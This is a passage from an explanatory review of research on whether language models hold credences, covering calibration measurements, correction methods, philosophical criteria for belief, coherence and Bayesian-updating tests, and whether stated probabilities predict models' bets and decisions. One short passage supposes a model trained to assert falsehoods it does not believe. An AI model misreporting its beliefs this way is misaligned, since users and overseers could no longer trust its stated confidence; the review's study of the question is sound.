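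Terranova and colleagues compared methods of eliciting a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, then verbal hedges such as "probably", and finally stated numbers. Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages. *Instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made stated probabilities better calibrated and token probabilities worse calibrated, although it made token probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

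Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, studied 16 African languages and English, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. On one test, AfriMMLU, stated probabilities were worse calibrated than token probabilities in the African languages but not in English. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. This difference almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that the models did as badly in English as in the African languages. Matching questions by their difficulty in English brought most of the difference back, but the models still got more of these questions wrong in the African languages. The lower AUROC in the African languages may therefore reflect how hard the questions were for the models as much as a poorer sense of what they know.

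### The strongest models

Some language models are no longer greatly overconfident in the probabilities they state. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, had 19 language models classify nearly 8,000 texts, for instance by whether they were polite or contained misinformation, and state a probability for each answer. The median calibration error across tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. These are about a tenth of the errors in the table above, although the tasks are different. High accuracy can't fully explain the low errors, since Opus 5's scores on individual tasks ranged from about 30 to 92 out of 100. The other 16 models had median errors above 0.157.

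Some strong models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions about spatial puzzles, calculations, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always saying 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of Google's more recent models in the study, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

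Equally accurate models can also differ in their stated probabilities. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% of the answers right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated probability was 97.9%, and Fable 5's was 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was 97.8%, but it got only 84.3% of the answers right.

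Calibration also depends on what a model is asked to estimate. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had models forecast football matches by giving probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately rate their overall confidence. Averaged over seven models, the match probabilities were roughly calibrated. The confidence ratings weren't calibrated as probabilities, but they were informative. The result given the highest probability occurred in 49.8% of the forecasts with the lowest confidence ratings and 73.1% of those with the highest.

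On Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures, a leading model was far too confident that it would succeed at very hard research. Good calibration on classifying texts is therefore no reason to trust a model's numbers on another kind of question. Token probabilities have been found to be better calibrated than stated ones, but outsiders mostly can't test this on the strongest models. None of the 19 services Ibrahim and Zaki used returned usable token probabilities.

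### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a model's numbers are consistently too high, an observer with a record of past answers can correct them. The simplest way is to replace each number with the success rate in its bin. On the record of the conjectures, a stated 85% would become 37.5% and a stated 55% would become about 5%. A smoother method, *Platt scaling*, fits a curve to the record:

corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* × *s* + *b*))), where *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

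Here *p* is the original number, and *a* and *b* are chosen to fit the past answers. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.69, the correction halves the odds, so 40% (odds of 2 to 3) becomes 25% (1 to 3).

If *a* is positive, the correction never changes the order of the answers, so it can't improve discrimination. Grimbly found that a model, starting with its most confident answers, could answer only 7.6% of AfriMMLU questions in the African languages without making errors more often than it did in English. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error but didn't change this share. A correction may also fail when the prompt changes. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities in one context did not work in another.

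A corrected probability is an observer's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, given the model's output and its record. It need not be the model's credence. Recording how often rain follows each barometer reading gives us calibrated probabilities of rain, even though a barometer has no beliefs. Similarly, if a friend is certain of everything but right 70% of the time, we may assign 70% to their next claim while they remain certain of it.

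Halving the odds turns the contest model's probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% into about 25%, 18%, 11% and 5%. These add up to only 59%, although one of the four contestants must win. We could scale them up to 100% again, but that would give A about 42% and undo the correction. The correction was a reasonable way to estimate whether the model's chosen answer is right, but it wasn't meant to describe a set of beliefs about all four contestants.

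Suppose a model states 40% for answers that are right 25% of the time. It may have a credence of 0.4 and be overconfident, have a credence of 0.25 and misreport it, or have no credence at all. All three cases would produce the same record of stated probabilities and outcomes, and would need the same correction from 40% to 25%.

### From a good record to a credence

Calibration alone doesn't show whether a model has credences. Overconfident people have credences despite being poorly calibrated, and forecasts based on a barometer can be well calibrated even though the barometer has none. But a model that is both well calibrated and good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, on questions it hasn't seen before, must be using some information about how likely it is to be right.

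A model's stated probabilities may carry information about the type of question rather than the particular answer. A model could learn to write 95% after simple sums and 5% after obscure birthdays. If those figures matched its accuracy on each type, it would be calibrated across the two and would separate right answers from wrong ones well, without having assessed any particular sum or date. Researchers can test for this by keeping the question the same and changing the answer.

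Kim and Kang gave five small models answers to rate. On average, the models gave a correct answer a probability only 0.056 higher than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave the correct answer a lower probability in 22% of pairs and the same probability in 46%. Wording had a larger effect, since when a correct answer had two accepted names, using the standard name instead of an alternative raised the stated probability by 0.114. Both names express the same proposition, so a credence in it shouldn't depend on which name the researchers use. These models' stated probabilities seem to reflect the question and the wording more than the truth of the answer. Researchers could run the same test on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing what either model believes, and it would be more informative about their credences than another measurement of calibration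 error.

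## Whether the numbers express credences the model has

If a model's stated probabilities were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and rewording an answer didn't change them, we would have some evidence that they express credences. We would still need to know whether language models have credences at all, and whether current methods would detect them. Keeling and Street defend three claims:

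- *Meaning*: researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally.
- *Existence*: it is plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- *Measurement*: even if language models have credences, current methods may not track them, in which case the attributions are generally false.

"The model is 75% confident" could be shorthand for something more modest, such as a fact about tokens or a useful number that someone got from the model. Keeling and Street reply that researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, not just those about which token comes next. Researchers also say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and a number produced by imitating a careful forecaster wouldn't achieve that. On the literal reading, a model's credence is the same kind of state as a person's, except that it runs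 on a computer instead of a brain.

A model's own reports are poor evidence that it has credences, because developers train models to reproduce the language of people who have them. A more promising argument is that credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment with commands like "move left" and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might sensitivity to patterns in text.

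Another kind of evidence comes from probes, which can predict from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. The activity therefore carries information about truth, but Keeling and Street point out that a state other than belief could carry this information, and that even a belief-like state need not come in degrees. A probe's outputs between 0 and 1 don't show that the state comes in degrees, because the probe would produce such numbers whatever kind of state it was applied to.

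### Doubts about each method

The probability a model states depends partly on chance. A model with a credence of 0.4 that A will win might write "40%" half the time and "35%" or "45%" the rest of the time. Keeling and Street conclude that no single reply can directly indicate the credence. This is a weak objection by itself, since people also vary in the numbers they give, and we could ask the model many times. Keeling and Street accept that if most of a hundred replies fell between 93% and 97%, it would be plausible to infer a credence of about 95%.

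Repeated answers have a different problem because their frequencies depend on settings the user chooses. Suppose a model asked "Will A win?" answers "Yes" 30% of the time and "No" 70% of the time at the standard temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it would answer "Yes" about 16% of the time, and at 2 about 40%. Another common setting limits the choice to the most likely tokens, including just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed some level. If that level is 60%, only "No" qualifies, and the model never answers "Yes". These settings don't change the trained network, so they can't change a credence stored in it.

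Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, which is usually 1, and leaving every token available. That removes the distortion caused by other sampling settings, but it gives us no reason to think that how often the model gives an answer matches its confidence in that answer. For example, a person with a credence of 0.3 in a claim doesn't normally say "yes" three times in ten when asked whether it is true.

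With token probabilities, the difficulty is getting from tokens to propositions, since several words can express agreement and some replies neither agree nor disagree. The obvious remedy is to divide the total probability of agreeing by the total for agreeing and disagreeing. Suppose that after "Will A win?" all ways of agreeing have a probability of 0.27 (0.20 of it for "Yes"), all ways of disagreeing have 0.63, and the remaining 0.10 goes to replies like "probably" and "triangle". The credence would then be

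0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.30.

This discards "triangle", but it also discards "probably", which does express an opinion about A. Keeling and Street object that nobody has explained why the methods should give right results, though they don't prove that any of the methods gives wrong ones.

### What a belief inside a model would have to be like

Bets and scoring rules may not motivate a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose to look inside it for a marker of truth or confidence that it uses when it produces text. Researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

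- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, treats rewordings alike, and also covers combinations of sentences.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, when producing its output.

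Accuracy is one criterion for attributing beliefs to a model, because true beliefs are meant to explain why models perform so well. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. We can't check accuracy on disputed claims, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although we might most like to know what a model believes about those.

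Early probes met the first criterion but failed the second. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes may have been detecting something like whether the words in a sentence belong together, which adding "not" doesn't change.

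Coherence isn't enough either. Collin Burns and colleagues developed a probe that needed no labels because it looked for a feature that took opposite values for a statement and its negation. Many features other than truth do this, at least roughly, such as whether most Westerners believe the statement. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this probe was also unreliable when sentences contained negations.

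Later probes did better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for representations that could handle negation and combinations of sentences. They also made a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its supposed truth signal, which is evidence that the model uses that signal. But even for statements about cities, the signal seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, but say better tools might find a common pattern.

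Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses its representation of truth by asking it whether statements were true. A belief should also affect answers to other questions. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could alter the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false. If the model then recommended the newspaper, it would probably be using that representation. To show that the model has a *credence*, they would also need to show that the strength of the signal matters, so that the model treats a claim it finds 60% likely differently from one it finds 95% likely.

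### Defining credence as readiness to agree

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think we can define a model's credences from its token probabilities. They first argue that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. On their view, a false belief is defective, but nothing is wrong with my imagining that I'm the head chef of a French restaurant just because I'm not one. The model's states have the function of predicting text, so being false doesn't make them defective either. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give them the function of being true, and they may then be beliefs.

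For a model with beliefs, the proposed definition is

credence in *p* = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent)),

where both probabilities are for replies to "Is it the case that *p*?" This is the rule that gave 0.30 above, and Keeling and Street reject it for leaving out "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such hedges out on purpose. A model that says "I'm certain" ought to have a high credence, and we can only check whether it does if the credence doesn't depend on the hedges. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't deal with Keeling and Street's other objection, that rewording the question can change the probabilities.

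Under this definition, training that changes only how a model talks can change its credence. Suppose developers teach the model to say "It's possible" instead of "Yes" when asked for a forecast, which moves 0.20 of probability from assent to hedges. The ratio is now 0.07 ÷ 0.70, so its credence has fallen from 0.30 to 0.10, although it has learned nothing about the contest. If they instead teach it always to commit to the likelier answer, "No" might get 0.99 of the probability, and the credence would be 0.01. A person could adopt either habit without becoming more or less confident. Ordinary training may have similar effects, since Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning made token probabilities worse calibrated.

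Defenders of the definition could say that training of this kind does change the model's credence, because a model's credence is just its readiness to agree. But then we couldn't explain why a model agrees by saying that it is confident, and we attribute credences in large part to give such explanations.

Hofweber and colleagues limit the definition to what they call *revealed belief* and say it won't work for models that have learned to lie. If a model were trained to claim that the sky is green, the definition would assign it a credence near 1 that the sky is green. So we need to know that a model isn't lying before we apply the definition, which would require some other evidence of what it believes.

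### Which contradictions count

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that A will win and also 0.6 that A won't, which is incoherent because the two should add up to 1. Whoever wins, its squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whereas credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is certain to be more accurate. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model trained to be truthful ought to be coherent. An incoherent model can still have credences, but it is irrational, unlike a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply.

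Many apparent contradictions aren't incoherent in this sense. Someone whose credence in A is 0.4 can answer "A" to "Who will win?" and "No" to "Will A win?", because the two questions offer different alternatives. Different probabilities for the same claim can also be reasonable if one conversation contains information that another lacks. And if a model gives 42% and 62% for a claim and its negation on separate runs, the extra four points may be random variation. The clearest evidence of incoherence is a set of probabilities for logically related propositions that can't all be right on the same information, even when averaged over many runs. For example, the contest model's true-or-false figures for the four contestants add up to 135%. If the excess remained after averaging, those figures couldn't all belong to one coherent set of credences.

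Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested four models with sums that a coherent judge's answers always satisfy, such as

P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*) = 0.

The models' answers often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble people's errors. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the models' answers varied most when the probability was middling and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's answers do.

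More recent models are more coherent, especially within a single conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether models' probabilities follow three rules: the probabilities of a full set of alternatives add up to 1, a claim is never more probable than something it implies, and two descriptions of the same thing get the same probability. The probabilities often broke these rules when they came from separate conversations, but those from the stronger models mostly followed them within a single conversation.

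Jhang measured a related difference, using character sketches like that of Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher. A person can't be more likely to drive a truck *and* belong to a birdwatching club than to drive a truck. Jhang asked for these probabilities both in separate conversations and all at once, then subtracted the probability of the less likely statement from that of the combination. Asking separately raised this difference by an average of 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. This average increase doesn't show that the models broke the rule more often. For Sonnet 5.5 and the higher Gemini setting, the combination got a lower average probability than the less likely statement even when Jhang asked separately.

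Coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of credences than it looks, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. If one of them gives A a 40% chance of winning, the model can subtract to get a 60% chance that A won't. Coherence across conversations is harder to produce this way, so it would be better evidence that the numbers come from a common source.

### Changing a probability in the light of evidence

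Credences should also respond correctly to evidence. By *Bayes' theorem*, the new odds on a claim are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The contest model gives A odds of 2 to 3. If the model is told that the judges praised A, and such praise is twice as likely if A will win as if A will lose, the odds should become 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%.

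Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how closely changes in token probabilities followed the theorem in five families of models without instruction tuning. Larger models followed it more closely, with a correlation of 0.906 between a model's score and the logarithm of its parameter count. Even so, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, conclude from their measurements of internal inconsistency that models don't follow it reliably. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that, without written reasoning, models failed to calculate even simple updates accurately.

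The order of the questions can also affect the answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models judged whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was a doctor or a nurse. Both groups' judgements were roughly Bayesian, but the order in which researchers asked for the probabilities substantially changed the final judgements, particularly the models'. The order carries no information about the person who performed the surgery, so it shouldn't affect a credence about them.

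Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 science questions, sometimes with a passage of text. Its average stated confidence was 85% with no passage, 94% with a helpful one and 71% with an irrelevant one. Irrelevant information shouldn't change a credence, but the drop to 71% may not be a mistake, because the model was rating whatever answer it had just given. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 53% with the irrelevant passage, so it must have changed some of its answers. Where it did, the two ratings were about different propositions and could differ without being incoherent.

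Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, avoided this problem by asking about the same statement before and after new information. For instance, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced such news with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In all 15 set-ups, news presented as something learned moved the probabilities in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average.

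| GPT-6.1 Sol | "Here is something else you learned" | "Someone said that" |
|---|---|---|
| Average change after supporting news | +25.9 points | +23.3 points |
| Average change after opposing news | −24.7 points | −16.5 points |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 9.2% | 11.7% |

Hearsay is weaker evidence, so the smaller changes after "Someone said that" aren't a sign of incoherence. We can't say whether they were the right size, since the data specify only which way each piece of news should move the probability. Jhang argues that models do more than discount hearsay, because changes in the wrong direction increased. But the before and after figures came from separate runs, and random variation will reverse a small change more often than a large one, so discounting alone could produce some of the increase.

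### Asking the same question again and again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether a model's probabilities stay stable when it answers the same question repeatedly and can see its earlier answers. They required the probabilities to have the *martingale property*, which means that the average of the possible next values equals the present value. Suppose the probability of "A" is 0.4, and it rises to 0.5 if the model answers "A". It must then fall to about 0.33 if the model gives another answer, because

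0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.4.

If the probability could be expected to rise, the model's present probability would already be too low by its own lights.

Earlier researchers found that models violated this condition in artificial tasks, such as producing random numbers. Kim, Lee and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In their main example, Llama's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently, or when the researchers trained the model to match its own later probabilities.

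They interpret this to mean that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't immediately access. Their accuracy figures make that doubtful. On common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, and also when its repeated answers began from five independent ones. Without those five, the repeated answers were right only 50% of the time. The probabilities settled at different values depending on how the sequence began, and the fact that they settled doesn't show which value is the model's belief. It is also odd that they moved at all, since a model's own guesses give it no new information about the world. The test permits such movement as long as it averages out.

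### People are incoherent too

People have credences even though they often break the rules of probability, for example by judging that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Jhang cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which people made this kind of error in 58.5% of judgements, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that nobody's credences are perfectly coherent and ask only that a model's be coherent enough for the idea of credence to be useful. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* adds that someone can truthfully hold and act on probabilities that don't fully obey the rules. So incoherence alone doesn't show that a model has no credences.

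We have plenty of evidence that people have degrees of confidence besides the probabilities they state, such as what they insure and when they double-check. With models, the stated numbers are often most of the evidence, so inconsistencies among them matter more than they do with people. Models make the same mistakes as people, but this is weak evidence that they have credences. They might make these mistakes because they judge probability as we do, or because they learned from text that contains our mistakes.

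The kind of incoherence also matters. If a model's stated probabilities are a few points off but change appropriately with the evidence, the model could have imprecise credences. This is harder to say of the small models Kim and Kang tested, whose stated probabilities depended more on which of two accepted names an answer used than on whether the answer was right.

### Whose credence it would be

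A coherence test requires that all the numbers belong to the same believer. When a person gives the numbers, they obviously do, but with a language model there are at least three candidates for the believer: the trained network, the model as it is in one conversation, and the character it is playing.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard model starts each conversation in the same state, with no memory of the others, but can learn temporarily from what it reads. If we tell the contest model in one conversation that B has withdrawn, it should raise its probability that A will win from 40% to about 57% there, while continuing to give 40% elsewhere. The same network gives both figures, so they can't both be its credence that A will win. The network could have a credence of 0.4 and a disposition to move to about 0.57 on learning that B is out, or we could attribute the credences to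 the model in each conversation instead.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* makes the second option more attractive for strong models, since their probabilities fit together better within a conversation than between conversations. But even within one conversation, a model may have no stable state behind its answers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a game in which a model secretly chooses something and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Researchers track which item the model favours after each question. A model might start with a cat and end with a dog while giving answers that fit both, such as "yes, it's an animal" and "yes, it's a common pet", so someone who saw only the answers would think it had kept to its choice.

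The probabilities a model writes may also belong to a character. We could ask a model to write a conversation in which an optimist gives A a 60% chance and a pessimist gives it 20%. The conflict wouldn't make the model incoherent, just as a novelist isn't incoherent because her characters disagree. If we then ask what the model itself thinks and it writes "40%", that could be the network's credence, or it could be what a third character, the helpful assistant, would say. Training the model to be a consistent assistant would make the 40% more stable, but wouldn't settle which it is.

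Researchers could look for an internal representation of "A will win" while the model writes as each of the three characters. If its strength stayed the same, and altering it changed all three forecasts, that would suggest the network has a credence that the characters draw on. If its strength changed with the character speaking, the numbers would be better evidence of what each character is supposed to think.

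## Whether elicited probabilities predict what a model chooses

People's credences affect what they do as well as what they say. Someone with a credence of 0.4 that A will win should accept a bet that gains $2 if A wins and loses $1 otherwise, but refuse the same bet at even money. If a model writes "40%" in one conversation, then accepts the first bet and refuses the second in others, it probably isn't writing "40%" only because that sounds like a forecast. The evidence would be stronger if the same number predicted many different choices.

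In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder test whether a model's elicited probabilities predict what it chooses. They treat the model's credence about a case as a single hidden number, infer it from some of the model's responses, and check how well it predicts the rest.

### Sixteen responses to one case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small open model Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social-science experiment, and the unknown is whether the average response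 was higher in condition A than in B.

The model gives 16 responses to each case. Three report a probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice among five phrases from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely". The other 13 are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. The model makes one decision without further guidance, and the other 12 come in matched sets of three.

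For example, one prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. Another offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. A third tells it that missing a case of the disease costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when

2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0,

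which means when *p* is more than 1/3. Not screening has an expected cost of 2*p* and screening has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so screening is better when *p* is more than 1/3. All three prompts therefore call for the same choice, at least from someone who cares only about the average result. In general, a bet at *r* to 1 matches a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1).

| Threshold | Bet | Cost of a miss |
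|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | gain 2 or lose 1 | 2 times a false alarm |
| 20% | gain 4 or lose 1 | 4 times a false alarm |
| 10% | gain 9 or lose 1 | 9 times a false alarm |
| 5% | gain 19 or lose 1 | 19 times a false alarm |

In the contest, a model with credences of 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B should answer yes to A and no to B on all three versions of the first row.

### The equations

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*. They assume that the probability a model states varies around it:

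stated probability ~ Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*).

This is a distribution of numbers between 0 and 1 whose average is *z*, and a larger *φ* makes it narrower. If *z* is 0.4 and *φ* is 23, the stated probabilities average 40% and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that

ln(chance of yes ÷ chance of no) = *a* + *b* × ln(*z* ÷ (1 − *z*)), with *b* > 0.

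They estimate *a* and *b* separately for each prompt. The two values together determine a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. *b* also determines how sharply the model's choices change there. If the threshold is 1/3 and *b* is 3, the model says yes 11% of the time when *z* is 0.2, 70% when it is 0.4 and 89% when it is 0.5. The reports with five options follow a similar equation with four cut-offs.

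With no restriction on the equations, one number could always "explain" all 16 responses, because its digits could encode them. Requiring *b* to be positive means that choices must rise with *z*. This makes *z* behave like a credence, since a bet on a claim looks better the more likely one thinks the claim is.

This holds even for a chooser who is only roughly rational, as Khurram Yamin and colleagues prove in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose the chooser picks a chance *q* of saying yes that makes

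*q* × *v* − *C*(*q*)

as large as possible. Here *v* is how much better yes is than no on average, given the chooser's credence, and *C*(*q*) stands for whatever stops it from always taking the better option, such as a habit. At a higher credence the advantage of yes is larger, say *v*′, and the chooser picks *q*′. Each choice must be at least as good in its own situation as the other would have been:

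*qv* − *C*(*q*) ≥ *q*′*v* − *C*(*q*′)

*q*′*v*′ − *C*(*q*′) ≥ *qv*′ − *C*(*q*).

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves (*q*′ − *q*)(*v*′ − *v*) ≥ 0. Since *v*′ is larger than *v*, *q*′ can't be smaller than *q*. So if yes is worth more when the claim is true, a higher credence never makes this chooser less likely to say yes. We can test this without knowing what the chooser values.

### How well one number predicts

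Smolin and Wilder estimated the equations from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured success by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which has the same scale as the AUROC.

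Highly capable models had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference, and neither did using more flexible curves.

For the best models, the single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together. Smolin and Wilder measured performance by how far concordance exceeded 0.5, the score for guessing. For example, if the other responses gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.88, it would recover 0.38 ÷ 0.40, or 95%, of their performance.

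In a harder test, they predicted responses to a kind of prompt they had not used to estimate the equations. For instance, they predicted bets from decisions about thresholds and costs alone. They could no longer estimate a threshold for each prompt, so they used the one the instructions implied. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, even in a domain also left out of the estimation, but became much worse for weaker models.

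Weaker models did worse partly because their thresholds changed with the wording. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the matching decision in another form. Such a model might screen a patient when *z* is 0.4 but turn down the 2-to-1 bet. This could be a kind of risk aversion, so it isn't necessarily irrational. But the stated probability then shows which cases the model finds more likely, not which bets it will take. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to the instructed ones.

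### Different reasoning, different numbers

All 16 responses concern the same case, so they will be correlated even if the model simply reacts to the patient's age and blood pressure each time. In that case, *z* may describe the patient's risk rather than any state of the model.

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation among the 25 answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. In the contest, this could mean that the average answer after a piece of reasoning is typically about 7 percentage points from 40%, and that individual answers are typically about 7 points from that average.

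They also collected all 16 responses after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Responses that followed different reasoning usually helped predict each other, but responses that followed the same reasoning generally did so better. The patient was the same throughout, so the difference must come from something the reasoning changed.

The model may have formed a credence while reasoning, or it may just be following the text it wrote. If the reasoning ends with "this looks unlikely", the model can follow that sentence both when it states a low probability and when it refuses a bet. In either case, part of what predicts the model's choices is specific to the conversation rather than to the trained network, so a probability from one conversation is a less reliable guide to choices in another.

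### Bets that don't match

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models for the probability of each event in 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In a separate prompt, they gave the models $100 and the market's probability, told them to form their own estimate, and required them to bet.

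The size of the best bet depends on the goal. If the market gives an event a probability of *m*, and a bettor with a higher credence *p* wants to maximise the average logarithm of their money, they should stake this share of it on "yes":

(*p* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*).

With a credence of 55.4% and a market probability of 45.4%, the best bet is about $18.30. For this goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than bets of $0 would have been.

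Working out the right stake is difficult, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether the models bet on the right side. No model did so more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Random variation is probably not the main reason, because a model's bets on the same question usually agreed under two different goals. The models seem to have bet fairly consistently, but not based on the probabilities they had given before.

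The models saw the market's probability only when betting, which may explain why their bets didn't match their estimates. A model that treated the market as evidence would move its estimate towards the market's probability but not past it, so it would bet less but not on the wrong side. However, the one worked example in the betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print is a bet on "yes". A model that copied the example would bet consistently and still contradict its own estimates. Comparing each bet with the estimate the model formed in the same reply would help to test this.

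The two studies also test different kinds of consistency. Suppose a model states a 40% probability for A and accepts bets only when its stated probability is at least 10 points above the market's. Its willingness to bet rises with its probabilities, so Smolin and Wilder's equations could predict its choices well. But if the market gives A 35% and the model has to bet, it might bet against A despite giving A a higher probability than the market does. Pal and colleagues would count that as a mismatch.

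Pal and colleagues also told models "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the models kept their answers. This experiment is closer to Smolin and Wilder's because it requires only that models keep their answers more often when they are more confident. A score of 1 means that a model always did so, and −1 means that it always kept its answers less often when it was more confident. When confidence was measured from token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.04, or 0.59 when confidence was measured from repeated answers. So GPT-4o looks fairly consistent on this test, although GPT models did badly at betting.

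The two studies also tested different models. Pal and colleagues tested seven, the newest from the Gemini 2.5 family, and none of them appears in Smolin and Wilder's study, which found that consistency increased with capability. Weaker models, a harder test and new information in the prompt could together explain most of the disagreement, but only giving the same models both sets of tasks could show how much each matters.

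Pal and colleagues offer two explanations. The elicitation methods may miss the confidence that a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence. They think both are partly true.

### Choices that contain extra information

Yamin and colleagues tested two settings of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 patients in each. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

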